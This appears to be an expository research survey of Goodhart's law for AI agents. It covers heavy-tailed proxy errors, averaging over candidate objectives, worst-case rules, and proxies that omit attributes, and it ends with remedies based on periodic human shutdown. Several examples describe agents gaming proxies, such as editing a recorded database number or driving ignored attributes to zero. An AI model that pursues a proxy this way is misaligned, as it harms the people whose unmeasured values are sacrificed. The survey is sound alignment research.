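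In the power-law case, when an overestimate has to be large, it is usually much larger than necessary. With a threshold of 10, a policy with a U of 0 needs an overestimate of at least 10. The average overestimate among such policies is 15, which gives an average V of 15. A policy with a U of 1 needs an overestimate of only 9, and the average is 13.5, which gives an average V of 14.5. Among the selected policies, average V is therefore highest where U is lowest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this strong Goodhart.

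Restricting the agent helps only in the power-law column, where expected U peaks when the agent selects roughly the top 3% of policies. For such errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb: select no more strictly than the top fraction √(1/r² − 1) of policies, where r is the correlation between U and V. That is about half of all policies for a correlation of 0.9, and 14% for 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. For the table's correlation the rule gives 10%, which is more cautious than the 3% that maximizes expected U.

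The rule can be far too cautious if U is also heavy-tailed. When U and the error both follow power laws and U has the heavier tail, the correlation between U and V among the selected policies approaches 1 as selection becomes stricter. Even in a simulation where the error had the heavier tail, harm began only when the agent selected about one policy in four million.

In numerical calculations with a log-normal error, U rose, fell and then rose above its first peak, so designers who stopped at the first decline would have missed the best policies. El-Mhamdi and Hoang have not proved this result and warn that the calculations may be unreliable.

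### When the error depends on U

Independence between the overestimate, V − U, and U is a strong assumption. It implies that V rises by one unit on average for every unit of U, even for the most extreme policies. If V were unrelated to U but had the same variance, the overestimate would have a correlation of −0.71 with U, because U appears in it with a minus sign.

When Kwa and colleagues first presented their work on heavy tails, forum readers objected to the assumption that the proxy's error is independent of the true value. One reader gave the example of an agent that counts smiles to measure happiness. Smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but in a world with far more lifelike dolls than people, the two have no connection. The error comes from moving to a different kind of world, not from random noise added to happiness. The researchers agreed that independence was a strong assumption.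 They had set out to study regressional Goodhart, and the dolls are a case of extremal Goodhart.

Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption. They first take U and the overestimate to be jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. When the agent selects policies with a V above a high threshold m, expected U is approximately

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

Suppose U has variance a = 1 and the overestimate has variance b = 0.25. If the two are independent, U rises by 0.80 for each unit of m. It rises by 0.68 if their covariance c is 0.4, and by 1.33 if c is −0.4. U keeps rising with m as long as U varies more than the overestimate. This is their benign case, in which the correlation between U and V among the selected policies still goes to zero.

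This is less reassuring than it looks, because assuming a joint normal model excludes the dolls from the start. The multiplier is the slope of the straight line that relates U to V across all policies, and in this model the same line holds at the extremes. If b is 4 and c is −1.5, the slope is −0.25 and optimisation does harm, but designers could have seen this from a sample of ordinary policies.

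In the paper's other case, U is never negative and large overestimates occur mainly where U is small. As the threshold rises, expected U falls towards zero, its lowest possible value, and it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. At a threshold ten times the smallest possible overestimate, the paper's approximation for expected U is 0.01 with a heavy tail and 0.0001 with a lighter one. So when the error depends on U, designers can't judge the danger only from how heavy the error's tail is.

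El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that dependence between the error and U can be even worse. In one construction, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of U, so routine checks would not reveal a problem. But its tail is slightly heavier where U is lower, which is enough to send expected U to minus infinity as selection on V becomes stricter.

They also simulated an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the user has already seen. The proxy used the right model of the user but too low a value for one number, the strength of this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, U and V had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest V had a U of 986, while the best version had a U of about 56,500.

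### Is strong Goodhart failure the default?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (October 2025) uses these results to argue that strong Goodhart is a "plausible default". Avoiding it requires the error to have a thinner tail than U. The paper considers this unlikely for a proxy for human preferences, because such a proxy leaves many things unconstrained and the error can grow along any of them.

The paper states that the proofs cover only particular families of distributions. Even if they generalise, having many unconstrained things doesn't imply a heavy tail, because many independent light-tailed errors add up to a light-tailed total. The total is heavy-tailed only if at least one error is heavy-tailed or the errors reinforce each other, as they may when an algorithm changes the people it learns from. Majka and El-Mhamdi's result also shows that a thinner tail isn't always safer.

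Experiments don't settle how often strong Goodhart occurs either. U declined in only about a fifth of the runs by Karwowski and colleagues, but those runs used random rewards in small worlds. Unrestrained maximisation of V left U below the base policy's level in all five settings that Laidlaw and colleagues tested, but the proxies in those settings were already suspected of being exploitable. The frequency depends on which proxies one counts, and nobody has a representative sample of the proxies that developers will use for future systems.

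This criticism weakens the paper's estimate of what is likely more than it weakens the practical advice. The paper recommends limiting optimisation, for example by stopping training early or restricting the model's capacity, because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Designers who can't rule out a disaster have a reason to do this even if they think one is improbable. But because they can't locate the breaking point, they also can't know how strict the limit should be.

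El-Mhamdi and Hoang speculate that whether a proxy fails badly depends less on how its designers built it than on whether losses in what people value can be much larger than gains. In practice V often has no extreme high values, for instance because a test has a maximum score. V can then greatly overestimate U only where U is hugely negative, so the tail of the error is essentially the tail of U's losses.

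## Which assumptions about human values make a restriction work?

Armstrong (2019) looked for the danger in what people value before El-Mhamdi and Hoang did. In *When Goodharting is optimal*, he argued that people fear maximising a proxy because they know something about their own values that they have not told the agent. If he is right, designers can build a useful restriction by working out what that knowledge is and writing it down.

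### When the likeliest objective is the right one to follow

In Armstrong's example, a robot starts between two squares and can move one square per turn or stay put. One candidate for U gives a point for every turn on the left square, and the other gives a point for every turn on the right. The robot assigns the first candidate a probability of 50.1% and the second 49.9%, and it cannot learn more. To maximise expected U, it goes left and stays there forever, so the second candidate has no effect on its behaviour despite being only 0.2 percentage points less likely.

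Armstrong argues that even an owner who wants the robot on the right should approve of the rule, although this looks like a Goodhart failure. Before she knows which candidate will come out ahead, she has an even chance that the robot will spend every turn on the right. If the robot kept walking back and forth, it would spend half its time in the middle and only a quarter on the right.

She would lose almost nothing, though, if the robot spent the first half of its time on one square and the second half on the other. Each turn is worth the same to her, so she is nearly indifferent between getting half the value for certain and having an even chance of getting all of it. Most people would not be so indifferent if their whole future were at stake.

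Rohin Shah pointed out in the comments, and Armstrong agreed, that the robot's inability to learn also matters. An agent that can gather information about U nearly always does worse if it immediately commits to the most likely candidate or to the average.

### What people know about their own values

The true objective may start with a low probability because human values are complicated and priors usually favour simple hypotheses. If each extra bit of description halves a candidate's probability, an objective that takes 20 bits more to describe than a simpler one starts out about a million times less likely. In the extreme case, the true objective isn't among the candidates at all. Averaging doesn't address this problem, which Armstrong considers probably the most important one to solve.

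The true objective U may also be hard to optimise. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that U is the number of people with flourishing lives and 1% sure that it is the number recorded in a database. With the same effort, it can give one more person a flourishing life or add 1,000 to the recorded number. The expected gains are 0.99 and 10, so it edits the database. Armstrong proposes first putting all the candidate objectives on a comparable scale. If the maximum the agent could achieve on each counts as 1, the expected gains from maximising them are 0.99 and 0.01. He adds that every standard way of rescaling introduces its own distortion.

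Another assumption is that human values have diminishing returns, so a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is worse than one with both. Armstrong gives the robot a mild version of this, in which the next turn on a square is worth 1/(1 + log n) after n turns there. He also discounts later rewards slightly so that an optimal policy exists. The robot then keeps returning to both squares forever, provided it gives each candidate some probability.

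A robot that seems to stay on one square forever may only be waiting a long time to switch. If we use natural logarithms and ignore the walk, a robot that is 90% sure of the left square should try the right-hand square after about 3,000 turns. At 99%, it should wait about 10⁴² turns. The agent therefore needs to know how fast returns diminish, which one commenter expected to be hard to infer.

Averaging works best when a policy that is good under one candidate is also fairly good under the rest. Suppose a third square is worth 0.7 points a turn under the "left" candidate and 0.5 under the "right" one. The robot expects 0.60 there, against 0.501 on the left square, so it chooses the third square, which is reasonably good under both. If the third square is instead worth 1.5 under one candidate and −0.1 under the other, the robot expects 0.70 and still goes there, even though the square is harmful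 under the second candidate.

### Three kinds of variable

Armstrong later built some of this knowledge into a formula. *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* sorts the things people may care about into three kinds:

- Valuable variables, which people want more of, at a roughly constant rate.
- Necessary variables, such as the existence of conscious minds, without which nothing else has value.
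- Variables that are disastrous when negative, for which suffering is the example.

For a known set of variables, the formula is

U = (sum of the valuable variables) × N − (sum of e^(−v) over the disastrous variables),

where N is 1 if no necessary variable is negative and 0 otherwise. A variable can appear more than once. Happiness might count as valuable in ordinary circumstances and as disastrous below some level, and two entries can keep a variable inside a range.

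The agent has a list of candidates for each kind of variable. It knows how many candidates on each list are real but not which ones, so it averages U over every possible selection. Suppose it has two possibly valuable variables, both at 10, five possibly necessary ones, all positive, and five possibly disastrous ones, all at zero, and that one on each list is real. The table shows how the agent evaluates some possible trades.

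| Policy | Expected value before losses | Chance that the necessary variable survives | Expected disaster penalty | Expected U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 10 | 100% | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| Give up one possibly necessary variable for 20% more value | 12 | 80% | 1.0 | 8.6 |
| Give up one possibly necessary variable for 40% more value | 14 | 80% | 1.0 | 10.2 |
| Push one possibly disastrous variable to −3 for 20% more value | 12 | 100% | 4.8 | 7.2 |
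| Push one possibly disastrous variable to −5 for 100% more value | 20 | 100% | 30.5 | −10.5 |

An agent that counted only the valuable variables would accept all four trades. This agent accepts only the trade in the third row, even though each sacrificed variable has just a one-in-five chance of mattering.

In the third row, however, the averaging protects people only to the extent that the possible gains are limited. The agent gives up a possibly necessary variable whenever doing so raises the valuable ones by more than 25%. The threshold is a further 33% for the second variable, 50% for the third and 100% for the fourth. It will never give up the fifth, because then nothing of value could survive. An agent powerful enough to double the valuable variables each time would give up four, leaving an 80% chance that everything is worthless. If the valuable variables could never exceed 12, it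 would not give up even one.

The restriction doesn't protect the valuable variables from each other, so the agent will reduce one of them to zero if another rises by more. This is deliberate, because a variable that people can't do without belongs on one of the other lists.

### Missing and mislabelled variables

The formula tolerates some mistakes. If the designers think two of the five candidate variables are necessary when only one is, the agent requires a gain of 67% instead of 25% before it gives up a variable. This makes the agent too cautious, but it still protects the right variables.

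Putting a variable on the wrong list is much worse. Suppose suffering belongs with the disastrous variables but the designers list it as valuable. The agent then counts a fall in that variable from 0 to −10 as a loss of 10 points and accepts it in exchange for a gain of 11 elsewhere. The true loss is about 22,000. Listing a necessary variable as valuable causes a similar problem, because the agent will trade it away at a constant rate until it is gone.

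A restriction fails if the agent's candidates leave out a variable that humans value. *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* acknowledges that if the candidates refer only to world GDP and human survival, no function of those two will make the agent care about human happiness. In the two-goods example, y was such a missing variable. Armstrong hopes that, in the longer term, an agent could add variables to its list as its knowledge grows.

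### Does averaging survive hard optimisation?

Abram Demski's critique *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* compares an average of imperfect objectives with one more imperfect objective. It then examines what would have to be true for the average to be safer.

One possible answer is that an agent uncertain about its objective hedges, avoiding policies that score slightly better under one candidate objective but terribly under another. Demski thinks this incentive is weak. An agent that considers paperclips and staples equally likely to be the right goal has no reason to make half of each. It might make an object that serves as both, but only if that object takes less than twice the material of a plain paperclip. Otherwise, the agent gets a higher expected score by making only one of the two.

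A commenter thought hedging would work better when the designers have confused a cause with its effects. An agent that treats endorphins as the whole of human happiness might fill the universe with drugged rats. If it gives half its weight to a better account of happiness, the policy that satisfies that account also produces plenty of endorphins, so it scores well on both. Pursuing the true cause tends to raise the false measures too, which gives real happiness an advantage that the dual-purpose paperclip lacks.

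Another possible answer is that a broad prior is good enough, as long as the true objective gets a reasonable weight. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* replies that any weight up to one half guarantees nothing. To see why, let every candidate score outcomes from 0 to 1, and let w be the true objective's weight. The outcome that is best for U has an average score of at least w, even if every other candidate gives it 0. The outcome that the agent chooses scores at most wU + (1 − w), even if every other candidate gives it 1. The agent picks the highest average, so wU + (1 − w) must be at least w, which gives

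U ≥ 2 − 1/w.

A weight of 0.9 guarantees a U of 0.89, and a weight of 0.6 guarantees 0.33. At 0.5 the guarantee reaches zero.

Demski noted that the real position should be better, since plausible candidates overlap with the true objective, and he suggested defining that overlap. A simple version is to suppose that every other candidate gives the truly best outcome a score of at least r. The same reasoning then gives

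U ≥ 1 − (1 − w)(1 − r)/w.

With a weight of only 0.1, an r of 0.95 guarantees a U of 0.55, but the guarantee disappears once r falls below about 0.89. The candidates must therefore agree closely about the best possible outcome, and that outcome is probably unlike anything in the data that made them plausible. Demski raised this worry in the thread. The candidates agree about familiar plans, but there are many more unfamiliar ones, and some of those will score very well on average even though one or two candidates on the list give them very low scores, because the other candidates' high scores outweigh the low ones.

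Armstrong replied under *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that the one-half rule applies only if the true objective is roughly linear in resources. If losing a key variable causes a steep loss, the agent will avoid losing it. Suppose a candidate with a weight of 0.1 normally scores between 0 and 1 but drops to −10 without its key variable. Sacrificing that variable lowers the average by at least 1, and the other candidates can raise it by at most 0.9 in total, so the agent leaves the variable alone. But the result depends on the scale. Some kinds of rescaling would compress that candidate's whole range into 0 to 1. Losing the variable then lowers the average by at most 0.1, and the agent may accept that.

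Demski agreed that some further assumption was necessary but was unsure about this one. He also mentioned that, instead of averaging the candidates' scores, one could raise each score to the power of its candidate's weight and multiply the results. A score of zero under any candidate then makes the whole product zero, so the agent never sacrifices one completely, but it can still come close. If the true objective has a weight of 0.1, letting its score fall to 0.01 while every other candidate scores 1 gives a product of 0.63, which beats a compromise that scores 0.6 under every candidate.

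### Learning and asking questions

An agent that learns should at least stop repeating the same mistake. Suppose options with an estimated value above 0.99 keep turning out to be worth 0.5. A calibrated agent, which corrects its estimates whenever they show a consistent bias, will lower its estimates for those options and prefer one estimated at 0.989. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* points out that Bayesian learning does not guarantee this correction unless one of the agent's hypotheses is true. Calibration would largely solve regressional Goodhart, but it requires many past cases, and extreme outcomes have few or none.

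One commenter expected the agent to solve the problem by consulting its overseer before acting, since it would learn a lot by asking whenever a plan scored very badly under any plausible candidate for human values. Demski answered that the value of information must have a limit, or the agent would commit the resources of a galaxy to studying ever finer details of human preferences. At some point no available evidence will separate the remaining candidates, and the agent will then maximise their average as hard as it can.

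*AISC team report* (2023), from a research project on limited optimisation, reached a similar conclusion. Maximising is right for an agent with ideal beliefs, but good priors are notoriously hard to specify. The actions that look best also tend to be far from those on which designers have data, so the agent depends most on its prior where nobody has checked it. Armstrong's approach therefore has a real but limited benefit. He said in the thread that extra information can reduce Goodhart effects, but that it was not clear whether it could remove them.

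### Averaging or the worst case?

If averaging across candidates can favor a policy that scores well on most of them but badly on the true one, designers could instead have the agent judge each policy by its lowest score on any candidate. Armstrong compares the two rules in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* and finds that the lowest-score rule is also dangerous, because it ignores how likely each candidate is.

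Suppose exactly one variable in a list of a trillion trillion is necessary, and the agent doesn't know which. An agent that considers only the worst case will refuse to let any of them go negative, whatever it could gain. If one is already negative, the worst case is that this variable is the necessary one and nothing else has any value. The agent will then cut the valuable variables to just above zero, however high they were, for the smallest chance of making the negative one positive. In the example with five possibly necessary variables, an averaging agent would keep the valuable ones because they still have an 80% chance of counting.

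Armstrong also argues more generally, though he admits he has not fully proven it, that anyone who prefers the worst-case rule must have a reason to think it avoids some particular harm. The designers can include that reason in the average, as a judgement about how bad the harm is and what they would give up to avoid it. He allows one practical exception, which is that people may be so bad at accounting for their own preferences that a crude rule works better than a clever one.

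A commenter replied with an example where it seems right to consider the worst case. A driver has to cross ground where an opponent has laid a limited number of landmines, some of them duds. She can't predict where he put them, but she knows he wants her to hit a live one.

A driver must choose between two roads, one of which has a mine with a 50% chance of being a dud. If she treats both roads as equally likely to be mined, she expects a 25% chance of an explosion on either, so she may as well always take the left. An opponent who anticipates this will mine the left road, which raises her risk to 50%. If she tosses a coin to choose, her risk is 25% wherever he puts the mine. She arrives at the coin toss by considering which placement would be worst for her.

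Armstrong's general argument can cover this case, since a driver who knows the opponent's aim can include it in her beliefs about the mines. But those beliefs then have to depend on how she chooses, which a fixed prior over the roads does not allow. The case also matters when there is no opponent. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* notes that guarantees that must hold in every possible situation are easiest to describe as a game against an adversary, and it cites quantilizers' randomness as a useful defence of this kind.

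Some rules fall between the two extremes. *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner (my Case for Less Doom)* suggests starting the agent with a range of priors, updating all of them on the evidence, and judging each plan by the most pessimistic updated prior. This lets evidence gradually rule out absurd worst cases, which never happens with a pure minimum over candidates.

### A proxy that leaves something out

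Averaging and planning for the worst case both require a complete list of variables. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) worked out what happens when the list is incomplete and resources are limited.

In this model, the state of the world is a set of attributes. U rises with every attribute, and so does the resource cost, which has a fixed limit. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value. The proxy V rises with some of the attributes and ignores at least one. The agent's path is unknown, but it will eventually push V as high as the limits allow.

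Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. U is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, so V counts only revenue and engagement. The table shows one possible path. Its starting values are invented, and no attribute can fall below zero.

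| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | V | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Over the last tenth or so of V's increase, U falls by nearly two points. Diversity and well-being end at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent settles on a final state, every attribute left out of V must be at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the agent could lower it without affecting V and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that V includes. V would then rise, so it could not have been at its maximum.

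Whether this is a disaster depends on how low the ignored attributes can go and how much they matter. The main theorem gives a condition under which the loss has no limit. The condition is that, if the attributes had no minimum values, the states that satisfy the resource limit and have a U of at least u would form a bounded region for every u. Going far enough in any direction would then either break the limit or reduce U below u. When this condition holds, maximising V pushes U down to any chosen level or below, whichever attributes V leaves out, as long as an ignored attribute can fall far enough. The converse also holds.

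The condition tends to hold when each attribute adds less value per unit of resources as it grows. The same diminishing returns made Armstrong's robot share its time between the squares. They give an agent that knows every variable a reason to spread its effort. An agent that is missing a variable keeps moving resources away from it, even as each unit moved loses more value there and adds less elsewhere.

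The two-goods example does not meet the condition, since a proxy that counted only y, the more valuable good, would do no harm.

### How bad does it have to get?

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), argues that this condition misses what matters in two ways.

The assumption can hold even when maximising the proxy does no harm. Suppose people's utility U is x + y, neither x nor y can fall below zero, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ can't exceed 20. An agent that maximises the proxy, x, ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0. If x and y both started at 3, U falls from 6 to about 4.25, but if both started at 2, U rises slightly from 4. The theorem guarantees a loss only if y can fall far enough, and the lower limit of zero prevents that here.

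The condition also fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get, because U then can't fall indefinitely. Even then, maximising a proxy can ruin nearly everything people have.

Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that in every best possible state, at least one ignored feature is above its minimum. Maximising V drives every ignored feature to its minimum, so the proxy maximiser misses the best outcome. This is the weaker of the two claims that people call Goodhart's law. Actual Balance requires that some ignored feature is above its minimum today, and that any possible state with that feature at its minimum would be worse than today. Maximising V then makes people worse off than doing nothing would, which is the stronger claim.

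Actual Balance is a modest assumption because it requires U only to rank outcomes, not to have a numerical scale or an unlimited worst case. It would hold if V omitted any variable that is currently secure and necessary in Armstrong's sense. It gives designers a reason to believe that their proxy fails at the maximum, even if they don't know which feature they forgot. But it implies only that the failure comes in the long run, so it doesn't help them decide when to stop.

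### Protecting what the proxy ignores

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is to stop the agent from changing any attribute that V leaves out. If V matches U whenever those attributes stay at their present values, every gain in V is an equal gain in U. In the recommender example, diversity and well-being stay at 6, revenue and engagement rise to about 3.7 each, and U goes from 18 to 19.5, three quarters of the possible gain. This remedy is difficult because the agent has to protect many things that nobody has written down. Existing proposals are meant to limit the agent's overall effect on the world, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do reliably.

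The other remedy is for people to replace the proxy, or switch the agent off, at regular intervals. This doesn't guarantee an improvement if the agent can be wasteful, because it might destroy a huge amount of well-being for a tiny increase in revenue before anyone reacts. The best guaranteed outcome is then a gain of zero, from switching the agent off immediately. The paper therefore assumes an efficient agent, which lowers an ignored attribute only as far as it must to raise the others.

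With such an agent, the designers should include in the proxy the attributes that currently add the most to U per unit of resources. In the example these are revenue and engagement, since attributes with lower values take fewer resources to raise. The designers should stop when all four attributes reach 5, the second row of the table, where U is at its maximum. In general, each small step improves the outcome as long as the agent changes the world slowly compared with how fast people can respond. Combining the two remedies does better still. If the proxy always covers the most and least rewarding attributes and the agent holds the others fixed, the process converges on the best possible outcome.

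Neth objects that the designers must be able to measure every feature and how much each one currently contributes to U. If they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy.

He suggests a less demanding version, in which people only have to notice whether life is getting better or worse and stop the agent when it gets worse. This may not lead to the best outcome, or to any improvement, but it prevents a long decline. It requires that the agent let people switch it off and that people notice the harm in time. Harm from a proxy may take years to appear, or may be mistaken for the effect of something else, such as a natural disaster.
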